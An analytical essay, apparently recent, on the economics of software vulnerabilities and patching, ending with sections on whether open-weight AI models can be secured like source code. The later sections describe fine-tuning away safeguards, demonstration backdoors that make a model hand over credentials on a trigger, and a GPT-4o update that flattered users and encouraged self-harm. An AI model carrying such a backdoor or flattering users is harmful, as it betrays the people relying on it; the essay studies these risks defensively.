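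Ozment and Schechter started with the version released in May 1998 and followed the system through 14 more versions over seven and a half years. They traced each reported vulnerability by hand to the date it entered the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the first version, and the two researchers called these foundational. Developers fixed 51 of the foundational vulnerabilities in the first three years of the study and 21 in the last three, and there was strong statistical evidence that reports were declining.

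The decline was "anything but brisk", however. The median lifetime of a foundational flaw was at least 2.6 years, counting only flaws that somebody eventually reported. That is close to Rescorla's best case. The two papers differ less on the speed of depletion than on whether the data can show it is happening at all, and the OpenBSD study has the better data on that question. Ozment later added a note to his earlier reply to Rescorla, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), saying that depletion had started later and proceeded more slowly than he first estimated.

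Reports may also have declined because people searched less hard. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. In OpenSSL, reports rose sharply after Heartbleed because the project finally had people to look for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla programs and the web server Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More people may have found more flaws, or more flaws may have drawn in more people. Either way, unless search effort has stayed the same, a fall in reports is poor evidence that fewer flaws remain.

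A longer study makes the decline look more durable. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from removing old mistakes, and that a project that stopped removing them could become more vulnerable again.

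OpenBSD's developers also added protections that make certain memory errors much harder to exploit, so some of the remaining flaws became less dangerous without anyone finding them. A count of flaws would not show this improvement. Ozment and Schechter could not include it in their figures and thought they had probably understated how much safer the system had become.

A project like OpenBSD has to deal with a large body of old code while new code keeps adding flaws. The other 53 vulnerabilities in the study arrived with later versions, more than one for every two foundational flaws that the developers removed. Even after all those versions, at least 61 percent of the code had not changed since 1998.

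### How long flaws last

Lifetimes in other open projects are longer still. Nikolaos Alexopoulos, who also led the study of vulnerability reporters, and colleagues measured them in 11 projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). Flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average before someone found and fixed them, according to the group's summary, TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. The average was about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. Heartbleed was public for two years before anyone reported it, much less than the OpenSSL average.

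GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, reached a similar figure from a much broader sample. It analyzed more than 45,000 active projects and found that vulnerabilities often go undetected for over four years, according to Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years*. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of the flaws it examined stayed unfixed for more than a year. It also found that a typical flaw took at least four separate changes to create, mostly by developers with a heavy workload and often during maintenance, so the people who maintain a program also add flaws to it.

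The stock of flaws can stay constant even when each flaw lasts for years. If a project steadily adds 120 flaws a year and each lasts four years, it will have about 480 at any time. Cutting the average lifetime to two years would halve that number. Chromium's shorter lifetimes are encouraging for that reason, and they are consistent with the unusual amount of money and automated testing that Google puts into the browser. But these averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, which may well last longest.

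### How often two people find the same flaw

Depletion protects people from an attacker only if defenders remove flaws that the attacker has found or would have found. That protection therefore depends on how often people independently find the same flaw, and estimates range from under 1 percent to over 20 percent.

A programmer, Thor Lancelot Simon, raised this question about Rescorla's argument almost immediately. In June 2004 he objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough. Ozment then examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that the company had credited more than one discoverer for just under 8 percent of flaws.

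Two larger studies appeared in 2017. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, obtained a private collection of exploits for zero-days dating from 2002 to 2016. Ablon used it in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* to measure how long such flaws stay unknown to the public and how often someone else finds and discloses them. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, though The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter survived less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more. RAND found no pattern that predicted which would last. Flaws in widely available programs did not become public any sooner, which counts against the idea that more users mean faster discovery.

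The chance that someone else had found a given flaw was 0.87 percent after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. A rediscovery rate therefore means little without a time period. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that RAND's collection of flaws was small and might be unusual. It also observed that RAND had measured how often secret flaws become public, which is not what worries many critics of government secrecy. RAND's method would not detect the overlap if two spy agencies held the same flaw and neither reported it.

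Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied the question from the defenders' side, using records of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery whenever two parties reported the same flaw before the patch came out.

| Program | Share of flaws that two or more parties reported |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
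| OpenSSL | about 3.5% (2 of 57) |
| All four | 12.7% |

The first version of their paper gave higher figures, 15 to 20 percent (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). They lowered the figures after finding that many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own testing machines reporting the same flaw repeatedly, or from one person reporting it twice.

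Both studies could be right about their own samples. People who report flaws in Chrome often use similar tools, and many hope for a bounty, so they would be expected to find some of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues noted that an intelligence agency has the skill to combine hard-to-use flaws into a working exploit, and nobody else may bother with those flaws. Their method stops counting when the patch appears, so it leaves out anyone who would have found the flaw later and makes quick rediscoveries look more typical than they are. Their finding that over 60 percent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month therefore needs some caution.

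Neither study directly compares the flaws defenders find with those attackers find, but Herr and colleagues mention one case that allows such a comparison. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency, one of the five serious vulnerabilities involved had already been found in use elsewhere and patched. That is 20 percent, but the sample is only five flaws, and nobody outside the agency knows how many others it had.

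For most pairs of searchers, then, the overlap in the flaws they find is fairly small. This supports Rescorla's case, since a flaw that one researcher finds is probably not one that an attacker is about to use. It also limits how much open access can improve security through depletion alone. The overlap is largest in popular programs where many people search with the same methods, and AI models may create those conditions in much more software.

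### A program with 1,000 flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, and its defenders find and remove 100 of them in a year. If an attacker knows of one of the original flaws, picked at random, there is a 10 percent chance that the defenders removed it. If he knows of five, he is almost certain to have at least one left.

The attacker's chances are worse if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 flaws are relatively easy to find, and that both the defenders and the attacker find only those. The defenders' 100 repairs then remove half of the flaws he could have found, so the chance that they fix his single flaw is 50 percent, five times as high as before. The other 800 flaws are still there for a more skilled attacker.

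Meanwhile, the developers keep adding features, which introduce 120 new flaws a year. Despite the 100 repairs, the program ends the year with 1,020 flaws. If the defenders keep removing a tenth of the flaws each year, the total will rise toward 1,200 and level off there, because a tenth of 1,200 is 120, which matches the number of new ones. The repairs are all worth making, but the program never gets closer to running out of flaws.

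If the defenders get a machine that lets them remove 600 flaws in a year, the stock falls to 520, including that year's new flaws, and there is a 60 percent chance that the attacker's single flaw is gone. If the machine keeps finding 60 percent of the existing flaws each year, the stock drops to about 330 the following year and eventually settles at 200, not zero, because new flaws keep arriving. To go lower, the developers have to stop some flaws before release. If the machine also checked new code before release and caught 60 percent of its flaws, only 48 a year would get through and the stock would settle at 80.

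If attackers have the machine too, the result depends heavily on whether it leads both sides to the same flaws.

| Who has the machine | Flaws left after a year | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, how many survive the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,020 | 1 | 0.9 on average |
| Defenders only | 520 | 1 | 0.4 on average |
| Both, each finding 600 at random | 520 | 600 | 240 on average |
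| Both, finding the same 600 | 520 | 600 | none |

In the third row, the defenders have removed most of the program's flaws, but the attacker is still far better off than before anyone had the machine. In the fourth row, he has no flaws left to exploit, at least on fully patched computers. Real searches would fall between these two cases. Two people running the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, but not all, because models give different answers on different runs and a skilled user will find more.

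The attacker in the last row has 600 working flaws until the patches are ready, and Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of how long such a period could last. If a program has had 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a way in. Suppose a new tool then makes everyone ten times faster. The factor of ten eventually cancels, just as λ did, but at first the attacker is using the new tool on software that defenders tested with the old ones, so he needs only 1,000 hours. The defenders have to spend 9,000 hours testing with the new tool before he needs 10,000 again.

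## Repair: do fixes arrive before attackers?

In the calculations above, a flaw counts as gone once defenders repair it, but the repair may take months to reach the program's users.

### One flaw, from discovery to theft

In early 2017 a security researcher privately reported a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit that companies use to build websites. Its maintainers confirmed the flaw, wrote a patch and announced both on March 6. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), such an announcement normally contains an identifying number, the affected versions, a severity rating and a short technical description. It should let customers determine whether the flaw affects them without giving attackers enough detail to reproduce it.

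Each organization that uses the program then has to find out which of its machines run an affected version, decide how urgent the patch is, check that it won't break anything, and install it. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, about Struts. Equifax circulated the warning, and within days its staff had patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one old web application.

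Intruders got in through that application on May 13, more than two months after the Struts maintainers released the patch. Equifax took another 76 days to notice them and shut the application down. By then the intruders had taken records on about 148 million Americans, in an operation that Murphy and Stone attribute to the Chinese state. Years earlier, an internal audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems. The company had not carried out these recommendations in time.

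### What attackers learn from a patch

A patch changes particular lines of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the flaw was. This comparison works on closed programs too. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that a computer could turn some of Microsoft's patches into working exploits, sometimes within minutes. The comparison is easier with open source software, because the changed lines are readable and often come with the programmers' explanation. The fix sometimes appears in the public code before the patched version is ready to download.

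A patch can also draw attention to similar mistakes nearby. In July 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product for organizations. Murphy and Stone report that within days Chinese state attackers were exploiting a similar flaw in SharePoint that Microsoft had not yet patched.

Security specialists have long accepted this drawback because they saw no good way to warn customers without also warning attackers. Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to identify the circumstances that determine whether a warning is worth giving.

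### Swire's model of disclosure

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explained the disagreement by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
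|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

Swire explained why computers and military bases tend to fall into different categories by looking at what happens to a hidden defense when people attack it. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser probably falls in. If he survives, he will walk around it next time, and if he has a radio, he can warn his friends to do the same. The owner can respond by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere, which puts the next trespasser in the same position as the first.

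The value of secrecy therefore depends on five variables: how well the hidden defense works against the first attack, how many attacks are possible, how much attackers learn from each one, how well they communicate with each other, and how fast the defender can change the defense. Swire rated each variable only as high or low, which is why *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) called the model "semi-mathematical". Those ratings still distinguish a military position from a web server that relies on attackers not knowing how its software works.

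| Variable | Hidden military position | Web server |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at the first attack | High: the attackers may die | Low: a failed attempt costs almost nothing |
| Number of attacks possible | Few | Almost unlimited |
| What attackers learn each time | Little, if nobody returns | A lot, since they can study every response |
| Communication among attackers | Often slow or broken | Worldwide and immediate |
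| Speed of altering the defense | Fast: soldiers can move the mines overnight | Slow: thousands of owners run the same program |

On these rankings, secrecy protects the military position well and the web server poorly. But secrecy does help surveillance, even on a computer network. An attacker who falls into a pit learns that it is there, but he may pass a hidden camera many times without noticing it. A bank could therefore publish its web server's code and still have good reason to keep its methods of detecting intruders secret.

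Aitel (2004), a security specialist who debated the model with Swire on a mailing list, thought that first-time attacks hardly existed in software, because an attacker can run his own copy of a program as often as he likes. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the software runs only on someone else's machine and access to it is limited. Aitel seems right about programs that people can buy or download, and Swire about many online services.

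A security announcement like the one for Struts best fits the information-sharing case, because it helps both attackers and defenders a great deal. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when no chain of command can make them act. A general can order every outpost to change its defenses, but the Struts maintainers had no such authority over Equifax, so they had to announce the flaw publicly and hope Equifax would act. The lack of a chain of command is a good reason to publish, but it also slows the installation of fixes.

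### Deadlines for vendors

Publication also puts pressure on the vendor, the company that has to write the patch. Suppose each week of delay causes $10 million in expected losses from attacks on the vendor's customers, of which the vendor bears $2 million through lost business. Finishing a week sooner would cost the vendor $5 million in overtime and testing. The vendor will take the extra week, even though finishing sooner would prevent losses worth twice what it cost.

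Now suppose the researcher who found the flaw will publish it on a fixed date, and a week without a patch after that date would cost customers $50 million and the vendor $10 million. The vendor now has a reason to spend the $5 million to finish on time, which would prevent those losses. If it still finishes a week late, publication will have cost its customers $50 million.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu analyzed this problem mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. They found that the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, that the public body should shorten the protected period to speed up the release, and that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better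 patch.

Vendors seem to respond to this pressure. In a 2010 study, Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that publishing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open source vendors also released patches faster than closed source vendors. The study was observational, so other differences between the flaws may explain part of the effect, but it is better evidence on open source patching speed than Schryen's comparison of 17 packages.

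Disclosure deadlines are now routine. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates disclosures, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90. Murphy and Stone cite Project Zero's figure that vendors fixed 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported within the deadline, including extensions, and conclude that for most systems writing the patch is not what delays repair. However, Project Zero deals mostly with large, well-funded vendors, and an unpaid maintainer like xz's Lasse Collin might miss more deadlines.

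### Do attackers reach open source flaws sooner?

Even if patches for open source software come out faster, attacks on it may too. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College examined about 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems, collected over two years from 960 clients of a security company. These systems raise an alert when they recognize an attempted attack. He matched the alerts with the flaws attackers were trying to exploit, and compared open with closed source software.

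Attacks on open-source flaws began about three days sooner than attacks on closed-source flaws and were nearly 50 percent more frequent, according to HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010). Ransbotham, quoted in LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, wrote that open-source flaws also carried a higher risk of exploitation and that attacks eventually reached more of the possible targets. His explanation was that attackers find it easier to build an exploit when they can read the code.

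The next day, Aitel objected in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010) that the data did not justify the conclusions without much more analysis, and he expected better analysis to contradict them. The data are clearly limited because alerts record attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. A detection system also raises alerts only for attacks it can recognize, and its makers may find those easier to describe when they too can read the code. Even if attackers do get a three-day head start, it matters less if the patch also comes out sooner.

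Ransbotham then studied disclosure with Sabyasachi Mitra. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, they found that when someone published a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more targets, but their total volume fell slightly. Perhaps owners who learned of the flaw earlier also protected themselves earlier. Their later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), again found that attacks spread faster and more widely after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. The effect was larger when many flaws became public around the same time, which suggests that attackers do better when defenders are busy.

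Together, these studies support coordinated disclosure over immediate publication. They are less useful for deciding whether code should be open, because the evidence comparing open and closed code comes mainly from Ransbotham's 2010 paper.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately told Log4j's volunteer maintainers about a flaw that had been in the public code since 2013. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record specially written text. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, affected software ranging from cloud services to the game Minecraft.

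The volunteer maintainers released a patched version on December 10, just over two weeks after the report. That was quick, but word of the flaw had already spread online, and the internet companies Cloudflare and Cisco later found traces of attacks from the first two days of December. The first patch was also incomplete, and the maintainers issued three more versions by the end of the month.

Installation took far longer, largely because many organizations did not know they were using Log4j. Google's researchers found that in more than 80 percent of the affected Java packages, Log4j was more than one level down, inside a component that another component needed. Updating it might mean waiting for several other projects to update first. One US federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. A year after the patch, roughly a third of new Log4j downloads were still vulnerable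 versions, according to Sonatype, the company that runs the main public library of Java packages.

In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years, "perhaps a decade or longer". It also reported that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, and that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. Slow repair therefore doesn't always lead to disaster, though the enormous publicity probably helped limit the damage in this case.

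Being open source had mixed effects on the repair of Log4j. Outsiders could examine the code, and the patch came quickly once they did. But anyone may copy Log4j into another product without telling the Log4j maintainers, so no one had a list of the people to warn. A company that sells closed software usually knows its customers and can sometimes install the patch for them.

### How fast attackers and defenders are now

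Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has estimated the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. These figures leave out zero-days.

More recent figures also show attackers moving early. In its review of 2025, the security company VulnCheck counted nearly 900 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared that year. Attackers had exploited about 29 percent of them on or before the day the flaw was published, up from about 24 percent in 2024. Google counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, nearly half of them in technology sold to businesses, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026).

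Defenders are slower than attackers. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches covers flaws in the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet, such as the gateways employees use to log in from home. Over a year, organizations fully fixed only 54 percent of these flaws, and the median time to fix them was 32 days. Any attacker on the internet can reach this equipment, so one would expect companies to patch it first.

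The five-day and 32-day figures are not strictly comparable, because they describe different flaws in different years. Mandiant counts only flaws that someone exploited, and attackers never use most published flaws. A company can leave many flaws unpatched without much harm if it quickly patches the ones attackers will use, but it has to guess which those are. The guess matters because many breaches begin with an exploited flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that attackers got in this way in 20 percent of breaches, nearly as many as through stolen passwords and other credentials. Mandiant's figure was 33 percent of the cases it investigated in which it could tell how the attackers got in.

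Zero-day attacks start before a flaw is made public, so publication doesn't cause them. Defenders can prevent more of them by finding flaws sooner, and more of the attacks that follow a patch by installing it faster. AI is changing both, but so far it seems to have shortened the time attackers need to exploit a patched flaw more than the time organizations take to install the patch.

Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to produce a working exploit from the patches for a newly announced flaw. While building a test of AI models' hacking ability, one of the two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the public record of code changes to exploit several serious known flaws within hours. Far more capable models have appeared since. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United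 States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* and thought it was too late to keep these abilities from criminals.

AI also helps defenders find flaws and draft patches, but this can leave maintainers with more work than they can do. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws overnight, of which 100 are real. If a person needs half an hour to check each suspected flaw and five hours to review and release each fix, maintainers face 1,000 hours of work. Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to checking reports and releasing fixes, especially in open source projects, where the number of maintainers does not grow with the number of reports. AI could do some of the checking, though someone still has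 to take responsibility for the release.

### Organizations that patch late

Chrome and most phones install updates mostly automatically, and a large cloud company can patch its own servers within hours. For software like this, the repair premise holds reasonably well. Murphy and Stone focus on what they call trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and take a long time to install patches. Such organizations are fairly common. In a 2025 UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

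Their neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers are scarce, and each attack used to take so much of their time that a small manufacturer was rarely worth it. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by reducing the effort each additional attack takes. Uren describes a hacker of limited skill who used AI models to break into at least 14 companies. If many more people can do this, a firm can no longer count on attackers finding it too uninteresting to target.

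Murphy and Stone accept that AI could help such firms too. A tool that continuously lists every machine and program on a network would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. But a company has to buy the tool, adapt it to its own systems and act on the results, and organizations that already struggle to staff a security team will be among the last to do so. They may also have trouble hiring help if attacks hit many of them at once. This part of the argument is a forecast, and Murphy and Stone have no measurements of how attacks on these firms have changed.

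In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that further investment by both attackers and defenders favors attackers when both invest little in a system, but favors defenders when both already invest heavily, because defenders can eventually find nearly every flaw. This gives some reason to expect that powerful AI will help defenders in the end. But as Murphy and Stone point out, the argument applies only to defenders who keep investing, and a clinic that never installs the patch gains nothing when Google's automated tools find and fix a flaw.

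In May 2017, a program called WannaCry spread across the world, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years, and that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The attack infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though the attackers collected only about $250,000. In England, it disrupted at least a third of the trusts that run public hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Some of the affected machines were scanners and other diagnostic equipment with Windows built in. A hospital often can't patch such a device itself, because the manufacturer has to test and approve the change first.

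Industrial equipment can be even harder to patch. After Heartbleed, website owners could protect themselves quickly by updating OpenSSL. But the same library was inside industrial control systems, whose owners had to wait for the manufacturer to obtain the corrected code, rebuild the device's software and test it. Murphy and Stone say that this took weeks, and that devices whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received a patch.

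## Transfer: are model weights like source code?

Every repair described so far was a change to source code. Someone read the code, corrected it and sent the correction to its users. Supporters of open access expect AI models to be repaired in a similar way. Mazin Gilbert, an executive director at the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, made this case in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* He conceded that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, but argued that this visibility also lets people fix them.

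Two faults are enough to test whether model weights are like source code. One is Heartbleed, a memory error in the OpenSSL library. The other is hypothetical. A company publishes a model's weights, and users discover that the model writes extremely good phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords.

### Reading the file and finding the fault

Heartbleed came from a missing check on the length of a message. A programmer who knew what to look for could find the lines responsible by reading the source code.

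People can't read weights the way they read source code. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has nearly 120 billion weights. Reading one per second would take more than 3,500 years and teach the reader almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. Publishing weights is therefore closer to distributing a finished program without its source code. Many developers also withhold the training data and code, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, but even those would show only what went into the model.

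Someone who tests the phishing model can report that it wrote a convincing fake bank message, but she can't say which weights to change. The skill draws on what the model learned about grammar, banking and office manners, mostly from harmless text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. They also treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that looked harmless.

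Harmful capabilities in a model can also be hard to separate from useful ones, unlike a bug such as Heartbleed. OpenSSL's users lost nothing useful when Heartbleed was removed, but the ability to write phishing emails is mostly the ability to write good emails. Casper and colleagues see the same difficulty with hacking, where the skills of attack and defense overlap closely.

### Writing a fix

Anyone who understood Heartbleed could write the missing check, and others could test it. Outsiders can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They could fine-tune the phishing model until it refuses to write fake bank messages. This would be useful to a company that wants a well-behaved assistant, but the model may still be able to write such messages. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards,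 so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome. Users can even weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose, and standard tests often miss the damage.

A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Zuckerberg suggested to Patel in 2024. O'Brien and others have shown that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. Their filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that a filter made little difference to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, so it would probably do little about phishing. It also has to happen before or during training, when usually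 only the developer has the data.

### Getting the fix to existing copies

Software patches often arrive late, but the people who need them generally want them. Equifax would have wanted to patch the web application it overlooked. A fix that removes a harmful ability from a model is different, because the people it is meant to stop would have to install it themselves. A fraudster who has downloaded the phishing model does not want a version that refuses to write phishing emails, even though his copy is the one that most needs changing.

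Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for other people's copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

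Publishing weights is irreversible in that the developer cannot recall the copies people already have or add safeguards to them later, though it can still release a safer successor. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) list many of the controls that developers give up when they release a model's weights. Most of these controls depend on running the model on the developer's own computers.

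| Safeguard | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | The developer runs the filter | The user can switch it off |
| Watching for misuse and closing accounts | The developer can see requests and refuse service | The developer sees nothing |
| Limiting how much someone can use | The developer sets the limit | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Training the model to refuse | Works until a user finds a way around it | The user can train the refusals away |
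| Leaving material out of training | Can keep the model from learning it | Remains in effect after release, but users can add material |
| Withdrawing or replacing the model | Affects every user at once | Affects only later downloads |

The last row suggests that Zuckerberg's point about everyone upgrading together describes a hosted model better than an open one. Many businesses would rather not upgrade together. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains that a company may have tested a model on hundreds of its own cases, and a provider's update can force it to repeat those tests. Downloaded weights stay the same until the user decides to change them, which benefits both the company and the fraudster.

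### The model as a tool

A criminal could use Heartbleed to attack people who relied on OpenSSL, but a model can also do some of an attacker's work, such as writing emails, which OpenSSL could not do. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. A company controls how people interact with a helper it hosts, but people can take an open-weight one home, where the company's safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

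Some of this misuse is well documented. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. For text models, CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under the usual search term for models that no longer refuse requests. Many are presumably variants of the same few models, and the count doesn't measure how many people misuse them. De Gregorio also cites a multiple-choice test of offensive hacking knowledge on which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored over 90 percent. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model could carry out an attack.

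Model weights may be less like source code than like the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers took from the National Security Agency. After the leak, nobody could get the tools back or make them harmless. Microsoft protected its customers by patching Windows, which the tools attacked.

### What outsiders can do with weights

Researchers can learn a lot from weights without reading them one by one. In interpretability research, they run a model, record the activity inside it and look for patterns that correspond to particular ideas or behaviors. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see how the answers change. An ordinary user of a hosted model sees only the answers. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

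Open weights also make independent testing easier. Testers can remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same version. People can adapt the model too. A hospital, for example, could train it on its own records without sending them to an AI company.

None of this yet lets anyone certify that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Testing ordinary software has the same limitation. But programmers can also read the code, and for some small, critical programs they can prove mathematically that certain errors are impossible, which nobody can do for a large language model.

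Some outside research can also be done without publishing a model's weights. AISI tests hosted models as well as open ones, and a developer could let selected researchers work with its weights in private. But the company then chooses who examines its product, and it may prefer friendly examiners.

### Hidden backdoors

Publication helped expose the backdoor in xz, because Andres Freund noticed a half-second delay and could trace it to the altered files. In 2026 researchers showed that someone could hide a backdoor in an open-weight model, where it would be much harder to trace.

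The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the altered model encountered its trigger during a programming task, it handed over the project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery warned companies with such a model that "almost nothing you run today would notice", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe separately planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's weights.

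The same two organizations had earlier tested 18 open models. Pillar Security wanted to know whether an attack it had first demonstrated on one model would work on others. The attack altered a file that accompanies the weights and left the weights themselves unchanged. According to NHI Mgmt Group, it could cut a model's factual accuracy from 90 percent to 15 percent. Even someone who could read weights perfectly would have missed it, just as someone who read only xz's public repository would have missed part of that backdoor.

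Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a backdoor responds only to one sequence of four words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁴, or ten million billion, possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 300 years to try them all. Real triggers may be easier to guess, and interpretability research may eventually provide other ways to find them.

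Researchers built all these backdoors as demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that any named Chinese open-weight model contains one. Customers of a hosted model would be even less likely to find a backdoor, since they can't examine the weights. But they get the model directly from its developer, while an open model may pass through several strangers who modify and repackage it.

A cryptographic signature confirms that a file matches the one its developer published, so it can detect tampering along the way. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* points out that a signed model can still contain a deliberate backdoor, so a signature doesn't protect users from a dishonest developer.

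### Guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft and Nvidia both signed the July letter in favor of open weights. In October they published joint guidance for companies that run such models, announced on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). They warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

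A bank that runs an open model can install its own filters, restrict who uses the model and have employees check its work. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend these measures, partly because companies can update them faster than a developer can retrain a model and redistribute the weights. They also advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. These steps can protect the bank from a faulty model, but they won't protect its customers from a fraudster who has the same model and ignores the guidance.

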